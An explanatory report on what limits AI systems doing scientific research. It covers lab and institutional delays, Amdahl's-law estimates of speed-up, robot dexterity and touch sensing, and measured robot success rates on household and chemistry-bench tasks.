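# Physical and institutional bottlenecks for AI systems that do research

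## What limits an AI system that does research

An AI researcher is an AI system that chooses research questions or experiments and interprets the results. Most are now built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text. These systems can search the scientific literature, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and prove theorems. In the experimental sciences, however, people still do much of the physical work, using instruments designed for human operators. These people work in universities, hospitals and companies that train researchers and approve their work. Scientists and AI developers disagree about how much this dependence on people will slow AI researchers down, and for how long.

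### From assistant to AI Scientist

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who helped build the first robot scientists, distinguishes four kinds of system that often share one name. A scientific assistant supports tasks such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer and need not interact with the physical world. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain, for example to find the temperature and concentrations that give the best yield of a chemical. An AI Scientist, in King's strict sense, also forms hypotheses, chooses experiments that could distinguish between them, and revises them based on the results. The term AI researcher covers the last three but not scientific assistants, because a person using an assistant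 makes the choices and draws the conclusions.

The idea of a machine that runs this whole cycle goes back to two robots. Adam, which King and colleagues described in papers of 2004 and 2009, studied the functions of yeast genes. It stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose growth experiments to distinguish among them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Its successor Eve, described in 2015, screened compounds for early drug discovery and used each batch of results to choose which compounds to test next, a design that self-driving laboratories still follow.

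Both robots had a limited set of options. Adam could choose among growth experiments, and Eve among compounds and test conditions, but people had decided beforehand what each robot could do and measure. King finds the same restriction in present systems and judges that none yet matches the breadth of a first-rate human scientist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about physical work. Robots and self-driving laboratories have shown that bounded tasks are feasible, but this does not show that these systems can work reliably and unattended in open surroundings.

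### One project from question to result

In one project on eye disease, an AI system proposed a treatment strategy and people did the laboratory work. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI research laboratory in San Francisco, built the system, called Robin, from three language-model agents. Two search the literature and the third analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin to look for new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, to swallow and digest debris. The researchers tested this with beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. They measured how brightly each cell glowed with a flow cytometer, an instrument that passes cells one at a time through laser light.

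| Step in the first round | What it chiefly needed | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the disease | Thought | People |
| Review 151 papers, compare ten disease mechanisms, propose a test | Thought | Robin |
| Review about 400 papers, propose 30 existing drugs, rank them | Thought | Robin |
| Take the top five candidates; choose the beads | Thought, and supplies at hand | People |
| Put 10,000 cells into each well of a 96-well plate | Hands | People |
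| Let the cells fill the wells, then leave them 7 more days | Waiting | Nobody |
| Dilute and add the drugs; leave for 1 hour | Hands, then waiting | People |
| Prepare and add the beads; leave for 3 hours | Hands, then waiting | People |
| Loosen the cells from the plate and wash them | Hands | People |
| Measure the glow of each cell | Instrument | Flow cytometer, with people attending |
| Analyse the readings and compare the drugs | Thought | Robin, on a prompt from people |

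The first round picked out a compound called Y-27632. Robin then suggested sequencing the RNA of treated cells to see which genes the compound had made more or less active. People did this experiment by hand too, extracting the RNA, preparing it with a series of kits and running it through a sequencer. A person also sorted the raw sequences and matched them to the human genome. Robin's analysis agent then found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin proposed further drugs, and people tested ten of them. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, performed best.

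In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) state that human researchers executed the physical experiments, and describe the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". That phrase slightly overstates Robin's role. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. Robin also wrote outlines of experiments rather than exact protocols, so people had to work out the steps at the bench. Its data analysis relied heavily on prompts from specialists. Even so, the AI did most of the reading, proposing and analysing, and none of the physical work. The whole effort, including building Robin, took two and a half months.

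Getting permission appears to have been a small obstacle at this stage. The cells belonged to a standard line that laboratories order from a cell bank, and most of the drugs came from catalogues. But a trial of ripasudil in patients with macular degeneration would need ethics approval. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the average wait for that approval was between 50 and 138 days. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) also lists delays from biosafety clearance, agreements to transfer materials between universities, and grants that take 12 to 18 months from submission to award.

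Like Robin, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for others to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports candidate drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that were supported by laboratory experiments on cells.

### Why mathematics and software are different

In mathematics and software, an AI system doing research faces almost none of these limits. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that during 2026 AI systems produced a steady run of proofs for open research problems, and that a large team of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program then checks every step, so the work requires no lab equipment or samples and no waiting for anything to grow. Computing power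 is still scarce, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Navier–Stokes solution took a good deal of capital.

Software research has the same advantage, because the code under study is also the apparatus. The AI Scientist, an early agentic system, explored machine learning ideas at a rate of about 50 every 12 hours. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven language-model research systems, and the three it credits with both generating hypotheses and executing experiments all work in computer science. Success in these fields is therefore good evidence about how well AI systems reason, but weak evidence about how fast they could do biology.

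### How a slow step caps the whole

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of the whole, so that speeding up the other steps gains little. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic in 1967 for machines that divide a calculation among many processors. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before, while the accelerated share shrinks to *f*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole project, *S*, is then

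*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, *S* stays below 1/(1 − *f*).

In a 100-week project, reading, planning, analysis and writing might take 60 weeks, so that *f* = 0.6, while bench work and approvals take the other 40. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, it takes 6 weeks and the project takes 46, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project still takes 40.6 weeks. Even if the thinking took no time, the other 40 weeks would remain, so the project can't go more than 2.5 times faster. With *f* = 0.9, the maximum speedup is 10 times. Once AI has cut the thinking to 6 weeks, making it instantaneous would save only those 6, whereas halving the bench work and approvals would save 20.

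The answer for a whole field depends on *f*, which few people have measured. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) suggests 90 per cent for pure mathematics and 30 per cent for commercial aviation, where engineers must build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. Duraisamy makes clear that these shares are illustrative guesses. They give ceilings of 10 and about 1.4.

In a more careful attempt for biomedicine, Hebenstreit and colleagues divide research into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication, and class only one, running experiments, as physical. They then model a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including 3 months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. If AI speeds up the cognitive work a hundredfold and the laboratory work stays the same, the project takes 12.2 months instead of 36, roughly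 a threefold gain. If automation also speeds up the rest of the laboratory work 25 times, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the 3 fixed months make up 83 per cent of it. Even if everything else took no time, those 3 months would limit the gain to twelvefold.

These factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, mostly on narrow tasks under favourable conditions. When the team asked eight senior biomedical researchers about them, seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. The classification of tasks is another reason for caution, because ethics approval and publication count as cognitive even though much of the time they take is spent waiting. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. An AI researcher that writes a manuscript in minutes does not shorten that wait.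 The share of biomedical research that AI can speed up without changes in laboratories and institutions is therefore smaller than the cognitive share, which was 67 per cent in the model and 73 per cent in the experts' own projects.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between the work that speeds up and the work that does not, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) stresses for computer hardware. In research the division can move, for instance if an AI researcher chooses its experiments so well that it needs fewer of them. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors often take on more work in the same time, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this point to AI agents. A thousand drug projects could run side by side, each as slow as before, and together yield many more drugs. But each would need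 its own cells, instruments and technicians. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues expect the backlog to move to the laboratory bench as hypotheses become easier to produce, unless investment in laboratories keeps up.

### Delays set by nature

Better machines or better organisation would speed up some of the research steps that remain slow. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from a drug designed with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. According to Blekhman, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Most of the time it saved had been spent on queues and handovers.

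Other delays come from the thing under study. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted noted that a study of what happens three months after a treatment takes three months. Cells divide at their own rate. Breeding a colony of mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no useful reading until the animals are old. A crop bred for drought has to grow for at least one season in varied climates. Doctors need years of follow-up to judge the safety and effect of treatments for cancer, chronic illness or neurodegenerative disease.

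Clinical trials face both institutional and physical delays. Researchers have to find patients, agree contracts and obtain approvals, and software that matches patients to trials may shorten the search. Better organisation can't shorten the time a treatment takes to show its effect. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of waiting for the effect itself, but they then have to show that the early sign predicts the outcome they care about.

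Natural delays, such as the time mice take to grow, limit how fast an AI system can do research, but they don't give people an advantage, because human teams have to wait just as long. People would have a lasting advantage only if they brought something to research that machines lack.

### The claim in three premises

The case for such an advantage comes down to three premises.

1. **Research needs skilled hands.** Experiments require people to handle cells, tissues, powders and fragile parts, and some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which its holders have never written down.
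2. **Research equipment presupposes those hands.** A pipetting robot can transfer liquids by itself while, in King's example, a technician loads its plates, opens packages, replaces tips and deals with faults.
3. **Research institutions produce and vouch for human experts.** Universities, laboratories and licensing bodies train people, keep them in careers and attest to their competence, and an AI researcher has to work through people who hold that standing.

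The first two premises depend on each other. A robot with hands as good as a technician's could use today's instruments as they are, so the second premise would lose most of its force. If instruments could load, clean and repair themselves, fewer experiments would need hands, which would weaken the first premise. The third premise could still hold after the other two no longer do, because a hospital ethics committee may want a qualified person to be responsible for a study however well a robot performs it.

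## Why the human hand is hard to match

Experiments still need human hands largely because robots lack dexterity, the skill of adjusting grip, force and position as an object responds to contact. *In good hands*, an article on robot manipulation, describes everyday handling as constant adaptation. Some adjustments must happen within milliseconds, as when someone steadies a slipping package or stops a knife just before it cuts into the table.

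### What counts as dexterity

Machines already outdo people in several abilities that can be mistaken for dexterity: precision (reaching the same position or delivering the same amount every time), strength, reach and mobility. A robot arm on a car assembly line is strong and precise and has a long reach, but it would still crush a paper cup if it followed a programmed path without detecting that the cup was giving way.

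People can easily mistake humanoid robots' skill at walking and dancing for progress on hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses in The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025) how dexterity has lagged while mobility has improved. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol who builds touch sensors, says in Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) that humanoids are "just a way of transporting hands to where they're needed". In a laboratory, an arm hanging from the ceiling would work as well if its hand were good enough.

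A liquid handler, a machine that follows a script to move measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates, is precise but not dexterous. It moves to stored coordinates, which works because a person has put every plate exactly where the script specifies. If a tube is leaning or its cap is still on, the machine can't correct the problem by touch.

Opening a stuck cap on a tube takes little precision and only moderate strength, but it takes dexterity. A person tightens their grip until their fingers stop sliding, twists harder, and eases off the moment the cap comes loose so the contents don't spill. Nobody can specify the right force in advance, because it depends on how tightly the last person closed the tube and whether anything has dried in the thread.

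Neuroscientists implant lenses in the brains of mice to watch nerve cells at work in a living animal, an operation that needs both precision and dexterity. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has performed it hundreds of times, described it to Nautilus. The surgeon anaesthetises the mouse and fits its head into a metal frame, with a bar on each side of the skull and the front teeth hooked over a third bar. An error of a few millimetres ruins the experiment. Beginners can spend half an hour fitting the head, and if the anaesthetic wears off they have to put the mouse under again. The frame then supplies much of the precision by holding the skull still while the surgeon measures from a landmark where the bones meet. But the landmark differs from mouse to mouse, so Chahyadinata adjusts the target by sight and feel. A machine could move a lens to given coordinates, but it is much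 harder to automate getting a limp animal safely into the frame and judging when the coordinates are wrong.

### What happens at contact

A robot reaching for a plastic tube can roughly locate it with its cameras, but it lacks information about how slippery the surface is, how far the plastic will bend and exactly where its fingers will land. These details start to matter once the fingers touch the tube.

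Friction decides whether the tube stays in the hand. Suppose two fingers hold a tube of weight *W* upright, each pressing with force *N*. The tube stays put only while

2*μN* ≥ *W*

where *μ*, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. A full tube of 50 grams weighs about 0.5 newtons. If it is dry and *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.5 newtons. If condensation lowers *μ* to 0.1, each finger has to press with 2.5 newtons, five times as hard. A camera can't measure *μ*, and a hand that always presses hard enough for the wettest tube will crush delicate objects. People get round this by gripping slightly harder than they need to and tightening when they feel the object begin to slip.

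The object also gives under pressure. Closing the fingers by another millimetre barely raises the force on a sponge but may crack a glass slide. A soft tube changes shape as the fingers close, which shifts the liquid inside and the points where the fingers touch the tube. A person or robot therefore has to judge how stiff the object is while already squeezing it.

Much of what the hand works on is out of sight, because fingers cover what they hold and parts that fit together hide the surfaces where they meet. The thread of a screw cap is inside the cap, so many people find its start by turning the cap backwards until it drops slightly, then turning it forwards. Using a manual pipette also depends on touch. The user presses the plunger to a first stop to draw up the right volume, and to a second, stiffer stop to expel the last drop. The user can feel the difference between the stops at once,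 but can see only that the plunger has moved a few millimetres.

Touch lets the hand correct its own movements. Each adjustment changes the contact, which produces new sensations that guide the next adjustment. Losing these sensations greatly impairs dexterity, even when the person can still see. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people with numbed fingertips struggle to strike a match or button a shirt.

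### Giving robots a sense of touch

Goldberg told Nautilus that the human hand has about 15,000 sensors, which respond to different pressures, frequencies and deformations, and that scientists don't fully understand how they work together. Engineers have tried to build substitutes since the 1960s. Some materials produce a voltage when squeezed, which suits them to detecting vibration but not steady pressure. Other sensors measure changes in electrical charge, but their readings drift with temperature and humidity. For decades commercial touch sensors were also fragile and cost thousands of dollars.

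The approach that revived the field records touch as images. GelSight, which researchers at MIT invented in 2009, is a pad of clear gel with a reflective skin. When an object presses into the pad, the skin takes on the object's shape. Coloured lights shine on the skin from different angles while a camera behind the gel records the shading. Because a slope facing the red light looks redder, software can work out the tilt of each small patch of skin and join the patches into a three-dimensional map with detail finer than a millimetre. Image-recognition programs can then learn to estimate force, texture and slip from the images.

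Even with good sensors, touch data is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there was no similar collection of touch data. Han and colleagues explain that every hour of touch data requires a hand fitted with sensors to physically handle objects. Sensors also differ in what they measure, how finely and how often, so a model trained on data from one sensor can't use readings from another.

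Touch data is also hard to label. Anyone can label a photograph of a peach, but according to Nautilus, it is unclear how a person would label the touch image of a nectarine, or of the same nectarine squeezed hard, and the distinctions that matter for handling are endless and subtle.

LingBot-Touch, a model that Han and colleagues at the robotics company Robbyant released in November 2026, avoids most of the labelling. The team collected 4,983 hours of touch recordings, two thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from robot hands under human control. The software first maps each sensor's measuring points onto a standard fingertip so that data from different sensors can be compared. It then hides most of the points and trains a network to predict an internal summary of what the hidden ones registered. Nobody has to label the recordings for this training because the correct answers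 are computed from the recordings themselves.

Touch is a sparse signal, which made training unstable at first. If the software hides each point with probability 0.8 and the object presses on *k* points, it hides all of them with probability of about 0.8*ᵏ*. For three points that is 51 per cent, so in about half of such recordings the network would have to predict a contact from input that contained no trace of it. The team began by hiding only 40 per cent of the points, which lowers that chance to about 6 per cent, and raised the share as training went on.

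The shortage of touch data is easing. *5,000 Hours of Touch, and Four Ways to Get It* describes five groups that tackled the problem within about a week. Their largest collection has more than 5,000 hours from robots with two gel sensors on every gripper. These collections are still small compared with the video available for training. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, cites collections of up to 100,000 hours of first-person video with tracked hand movements.

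### Why a box is easier than a powder

Warehouse robots can move boxes all day because boxes are about the easiest objects to handle. They are rigid, opaque and flat-sided, and they stay where the robot puts them. A camera can capture nearly all the information the robot needs, and gripping a box somewhat too hard does no harm. Laboratory materials lack one or more of these properties.

Powders behave partly like solids and partly like liquids. Identical taps on a spatula can release nothing, a few grains, or a small avalanche, depending on how damp the powder is and how tightly it has packed. Static electricity makes fine powder cling to plastic. A person weighing out ten milligrams watches the balance and adjusts the tapping as they go.

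Viscous liquids such as glycerol flow slowly into a pipette tip. If the plunger rises at the speed that suits water, the liquid lags behind, air enters the tip, and the pipette draws too little. A film also stays on the wall of the tip after dispensing. A machine can handle a known liquid with a slower program, but with an unfamiliar mixture it has to detect the lag.

Many of the depth cameras that robots use to judge distance fail on clear glass. These cameras send out infrared light and measure what returns, but glass lets the light through or bends it, so the camera may report the distance to the bench behind a beaker instead of to the beaker. Ordinary colour cameras still pick up edges and reflections, but these shift with the lighting.

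Live animals combine most of these problems. They are soft, they breathe and move, no two have the same shape, and too strong a grip injures them. A robot can practise on ten thousand boxes and discard the ones it breaks, but training it this way on mice would be unethical and too expensive.

### How a robot policy learns

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements. It is usually trained to imitate people. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the common set-up in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. An operator either moves one copy of a robot by hand while a second copy follows, or uses a virtual-reality headset and controllers to steer the robot. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times while the computer records the robot's sensor readings and movements.

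In the simplest version of the training, *o* stands for what the robot sensed at one moment and *a* for the movement the operator made next. The policy *π* takes in *o* and outputs a movement of its own. Training adjusts the policy to make the sum of the squared differences,

Σ ‖*π*(*o*) − *a*‖²,

as small as possible over all the recorded moments. Current systems use more elaborate versions and predict a short run of movements at a time, but the aim is the same: to do what the operator would have done on seeing the same thing.

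Most modern robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a model already trained on text and images. As *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7* recounts, Google's RT-2 showed in 2023 that such a model could output robot movements in the same form as words. Developers then train the model on movements from many tasks, and finally on the task at hand. The training on many tasks matters a great deal. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops robot policies, compared its own model with an image-and-language model that had skipped this stage. The second model failed every household task, even after training on examples of each.

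Most policies take in camera images, a written instruction and proprioception, the robot's reading of its own joint positions. Nautilus lists seven major robot models released up to 2024, none of which used touch. Holson says operators usually get no force feedback through the controls either, so they can only demonstrate what a person could do with numb hands. If an operator does feel something that the robot doesn't record, it is missing from *o*, and the policy can learn from it only through its visible effects.

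Imitation also teaches a robot little about recovering from mistakes. A skilled operator rarely drops the tube, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after a drop. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers the hardest part to be recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do about it. Developers can expose a robot to its own mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which they let it practise and reward it for succeeding.

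### Holson's tasks

In September 2025 Holson set robots fifteen household tasks, chosen to be beyond what they could then learn by imitation from cameras. Turning a key in a lock seemed to need fingers that could shift the key within the hand. Turning a sock inside out meant reaching into it and pinching the far end. Peeling an orange without tools needed strong, precise fingertips, and spreading peanut butter seemed to need a sense of force. Holson expected it to take a year to a year and a half before robots could do the hardest tasks.

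Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robots had simple pincer grippers and no force sensing, and for most tasks the company collected less than nine hours of demonstrations. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

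The victory was less complete than some accounts suggest. Physical Intelligence says that its gripper could not peel an orange, so it gave the robot a tool, which broke the rules. The company did not count the result as a success, although Nautilus lists orange peeling among the tasks it solved. For the key task, Holson wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had the robot pick a key up from a table. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, Holson still listed tool-free peeling and a one-handed version of the key task as unclaimed. The robot did complete the sock task on the original terms, after about eight hours of demonstrations. The policies' average success rate was 52 per cent.

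In April 2026, only seven months after Holson set the task, the Chinese company Xingdong Era closed one of the gaps. Its robot hands peeled an orange without a tool, as GMT8 Press reported in *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). They were also 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence had been with a tool.

### Whether cameras are enough

The robots managed without force sensors partly because the effects of force are often visible. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can record the gripper's rubber bending and the object deforming. Holson explains that when a robot spreads peanut butter, its camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening, and a policy can learn to infer the force from that. Cameras are also cheaper and sturdier than touch sensors. Holson concludes, in a passage Nautilus quotes, that useful manipulation becomes "a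 data collection problem—not an invention problem" if vision keeps proving good enough for harder tasks.

In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence argues that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables years ago if they had had the intelligence to control them. On this view, a better hand widens the range of tasks a robot could do, but intelligence remains the bottleneck.

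Goldberg and Lepora are more doubtful. Goldberg says that researchers do not understand how to replicate human dexterity and are "not even close", and that a laboratory robot would have to handle delicate things such as crystals and animals. Lepora calls the need for touch "a trillion-dollar question". He finds the camera-based demonstrations impressive but thinks relying on vision alone is risky, because returns may diminish as tasks get harder. He also has yet to see such robots use tools properly. Physical Intelligence's robot did use a knife to make a sandwich, so this objection depends on how demanding the tool use must be, since spreading peanut butter is much easier than dissecting tissue with fine forceps.

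The most direct evidence that touch matters comes from Han and colleagues, who trained four existing policies on 26 tasks with two kinds of robot hand, using the same demonstrations with and without touch data. Adding touch through LingBot-Touch raised every policy's average success rate by 14 to 25 percentage points. For π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, the rate rose from 48.1 to 69.9 per cent. The gains were largest at moments that depended on something a camera can't make out, such as whether a cap had broken loose or a zip had engaged.

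Feeding in the raw sensor readings helped much less, and in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy it made the robot perform worse. One policy's success at moving an egg fell from 65 to 29 per cent. A few hundred demonstrations are too few for a policy to learn from scratch what thousands of faint signals mean, and the signals interfere with its use of the images it can already interpret. A robot therefore needs prior training in interpreting touch as well as the sensors, which may help to explain why cameras were more useful than touch sensors for so long.

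These results show that touch helps, but not that a robot needs it. The team chose tasks in which touch matters and kept the number of demonstrations fixed, so more video might have narrowed the gap. On cap twisting, π0.5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time with vision but no touch, and 91 per cent with both. Adding touch therefore eliminated more than half of the failures, which would matter in an experiment that involves opening a hundred tubes.

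Developers have begun to treat touch as a normal input. NVIDIA and Berkeley have released T-Rex, a policy with a slower part that plans movements from images and a faster part that corrects them by touch. The faster part processes four touch updates for each visual one, according to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA and Berkeley open source T-Rex tactile robot model*. The workshop *Tactile Sensing for Robotic Foundation Models* starts from the premise that touch is useful and focuses on which kind of sensor is realistic for whole fleets of robots.

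### The hands of 2026

Robot hands have improved quickly and become much cheaper. According to Pei's survey, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-established research model, costs more than $100,000, while a newer hand with 22 independently driven joints sells for about $6,500. Even low-cost hands can now form all 33 grips in a standard classification of human grasps. Forming the right grip is therefore no longer the main obstacle, and hands differ more in how well they sense and control force than in which grips they can form.

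Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, introduced its Helix 02 policy in January 2026. Nautilus describes a single neural network that combines images from the head, wrists and palms with fingertip touch and the position of every joint. Figure's robot used it to pick up individual pills and unload a dishwasher. Nautilus considers such tasks nearly impossible with vision alone. The demonstration can't establish this, because the policy always had touch and joint-position data as well as images, and Physical Intelligence's results are a reason to doubt it.

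The most delicate work so far came from OmniHand 3 Ultra, a hand made by Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robotics company AgiBot. It has 21 independently driven joints, camera-based touch sensors in the fingertips and other touch sensors across the palm. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, reports that Agilink asked Fu Xianghong, a master of Suzhou embroidery, to train the hand. A video released on 30 September 2026 shows it threading a needle whose eye is at most 0.15 millimetres wide, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidx), in *机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* (2026).

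Silk poses some of the same problems as laboratory materials because it changes during handling. To get a fine enough thread, an embroiderer splits a strand in two, then splits the halves, and so on until there are sixteen. Each split alters the tension and position of the remaining strands, which determines how to make the next one. The hand made the first two or three splits by itself, which is clear progress on soft, thin materials, but it needed the teacher's help with the later ones, where small errors build up.

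### What a demonstration shows

An honest video of a robot completing a task proves that the task is possible with that hardware and method of control. This is useful because even informed people can badly misjudge what is possible, as Holson's tasks show. But viewers also need to know whether a person or a policy was controlling the robot. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, Agilink's OmniHand won events in opening bottles and connecting cables. MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* explains that a person was steering the hand with a sensor glove. The wins are good evidence that the fingers can do these tasks, which supports Hausman's view of the bottleneck, but they are no evidence that a policy can control the fingers well enough to do them.

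A robot that succeeds once may also fail in other conditions. Holson thinks that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. This may have changed with π0.7, released in April 2026, which the company describes as a "step-change in generalization". Speed can matter too. Holson allowed robots ten times as long as he took, and none of his first tasks required a quick reaction, so a robot could pass them all and still be too slow to catch a falling flask.

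Finally, a robot can make the movements a task calls for without achieving the task's purpose. Some of Holson's readers complained that the cleaning robots were only waving a sponge about, so for the second round he asked for a ketchup spill to be wiped up with no residue. Pei warns more generally that completing a task does not show that a robot handled it in a physically correct way. A video of a laboratory robot might show it moving every cell sample to the right well, but not that it killed the cells by squeezing the liquid out too hard.

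## How reliably robots handle laboratory tasks

An experiment may have dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Researchers therefore need to know the end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts in which every step succeeds. In 2026 several groups measured how close robots come to completing entire procedures at the laboratory bench.

### A robot hand at the chemistry bench

*LabDex* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of chemistry tasks released in August, provides the most detailed results from real glassware. The robot consists of a Franka Research 3 arm, three cameras and an XHand, a many-fingered hand with 12 controlled joints. An operator wearing a sensor glove steered it through each task 200 times, and the team trained three robot policies on the recordings. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, with the objects in varying positions that the demonstrations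 had covered. An attempt succeeded if the objects reached their target state, within a set tolerance, and stayed there for two seconds.

The tasks have three levels. Single skills include picking up a beaker and switching on a heater. Combined tasks use two or three skills in sequence, such as picking up a beaker, pouring from it and putting it back. The longest task is a workflow of seven skills in which the robot adds salt to a flask through a funnel.

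The best policy was π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that also improved with touch data. It averaged 57 per cent over 26 single skills, compared with 34 per cent for ACT, an imitation method from 2023, and 2 per cent for Diffusion Policy, another established method.

| Type of skill | π0.5's average success | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Placing | 92% | Weighing funnel onto the table, 100%; round flask onto the heater, 78% |
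| Shaking | 88% | Test tube, 88% |
| Pouring | 66% | Water from a beaker, 94%; salt from a weighing funnel, 26% |
| Picking up | 46% | 200 ml beaker, 100%; graduated cylinder, 4% |
| Stirring | 46% | Glass rod in a beaker, 46% |
| Inserting | 30% | Glass rod into a rack, 52%; funnel into a flask, 20% |
| Pressing | 12% | Heater switch, 12% |

Placing is easy because the robot already holds the object and only has to move it to the right spot. Thin glassware is hard to pick up because the robot misses it if its fingers are slightly out of position. Tang and colleagues suggest that the lack of touch sensing explains the low score on pressing, although they tested only one switch.

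Some of these failures may reflect too little training. On one task, π0.5 succeeded 30 per cent of the time after 50 demonstrations, 34 per cent after 100 and every time after 200. But the robot, which always picked up a 200 ml beaker that stood alone, never did so when a 100 ml beaker stood nearby. After training on six grasping tasks, it picked up a beaker of a new size 96 per cent of the time, but it picked up a reagent bottle only 20 per cent of the time and never picked up a three-necked flask.

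Robots also struggle in unfamiliar surroundings outside the laboratory. In September 2026, Figure's Helix 2.5 policy completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 homes that were new to it. This is close to π0.5's average on single laboratory skills, but Figure's test was harder in one respect, because LabDex kept the bench and most of the objects the same between training and testing.

### From single skills to whole procedures

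On the combined tasks, π0.5 completed an average of 0.73 skills per attempt, so it usually failed at the first or second skill. It put the 200 ml beaker on a balance in 88 per cent of attempts but never picked up the graduated cylinder. Its end-to-end success rate averaged about 22 per cent across the nine combined tasks, and four fifths of its successes came from the two tasks of putting a beaker on a balance.

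No policy finished the seven-skill workflow. In 50 attempts, π0.5 picked up the funnel 27 times but seated it in the flask only once. In that run, it then poured the salt and put the weighing funnel back, but failed to remove the first funnel. It completed an average of 0.62 of the seven skills per attempt.

All these results come from the real robot. Tang and colleagues also built a simulated version, in which π0.5 had an average success rate of 44 per cent on six single skills after 50 demonstrations of each. As on the real robot, it failed completely with the graduated cylinder, but the results for some other skills differed widely. It put a beaker on the balance in 2 per cent of simulated attempts and 90 per cent of real ones. The difference in the number of demonstrations may account for part of this gap, but π0.5 picked up a round-bottomed flask more often in simulation (56 per cent)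 than in reality (12 per cent).

Long procedures are hard even for a robot that does well on each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure in one step doesn't affect the chances of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability

*pⁿ*

| Success per step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 2% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 0.6% |
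| 99% | 93% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps would complete a 100-step procedure in only 37 per cent of attempts. Cutting its error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent per step would raise that to 90 per cent.

The formula applies to steps in series, where each depends on the one before. If a robot opens a hundred separate tubes and drops nine, it may still have 91 usable samples, but dropping the flask that holds the only batch of a compound ends the experiment.

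Multiplying single-skill scores can also give a wrong estimate of how often a robot will complete a whole procedure, because the steps are not independent. When tested on each skill separately, π0.5 picked up a beaker in 86 per cent of attempts, poured from it in 94 per cent and put it back in 96 per cent. Multiplying these scores gives an expected success rate of 78 per cent, but π0.5 never completed all three steps in a row. It got as far as pouring in 16 of 50 attempts and did not put the beaker back in any of them. ACT completed the sequence in 48 per cent of attempts, compared with the 26 per cent expected from its single-skill scores.

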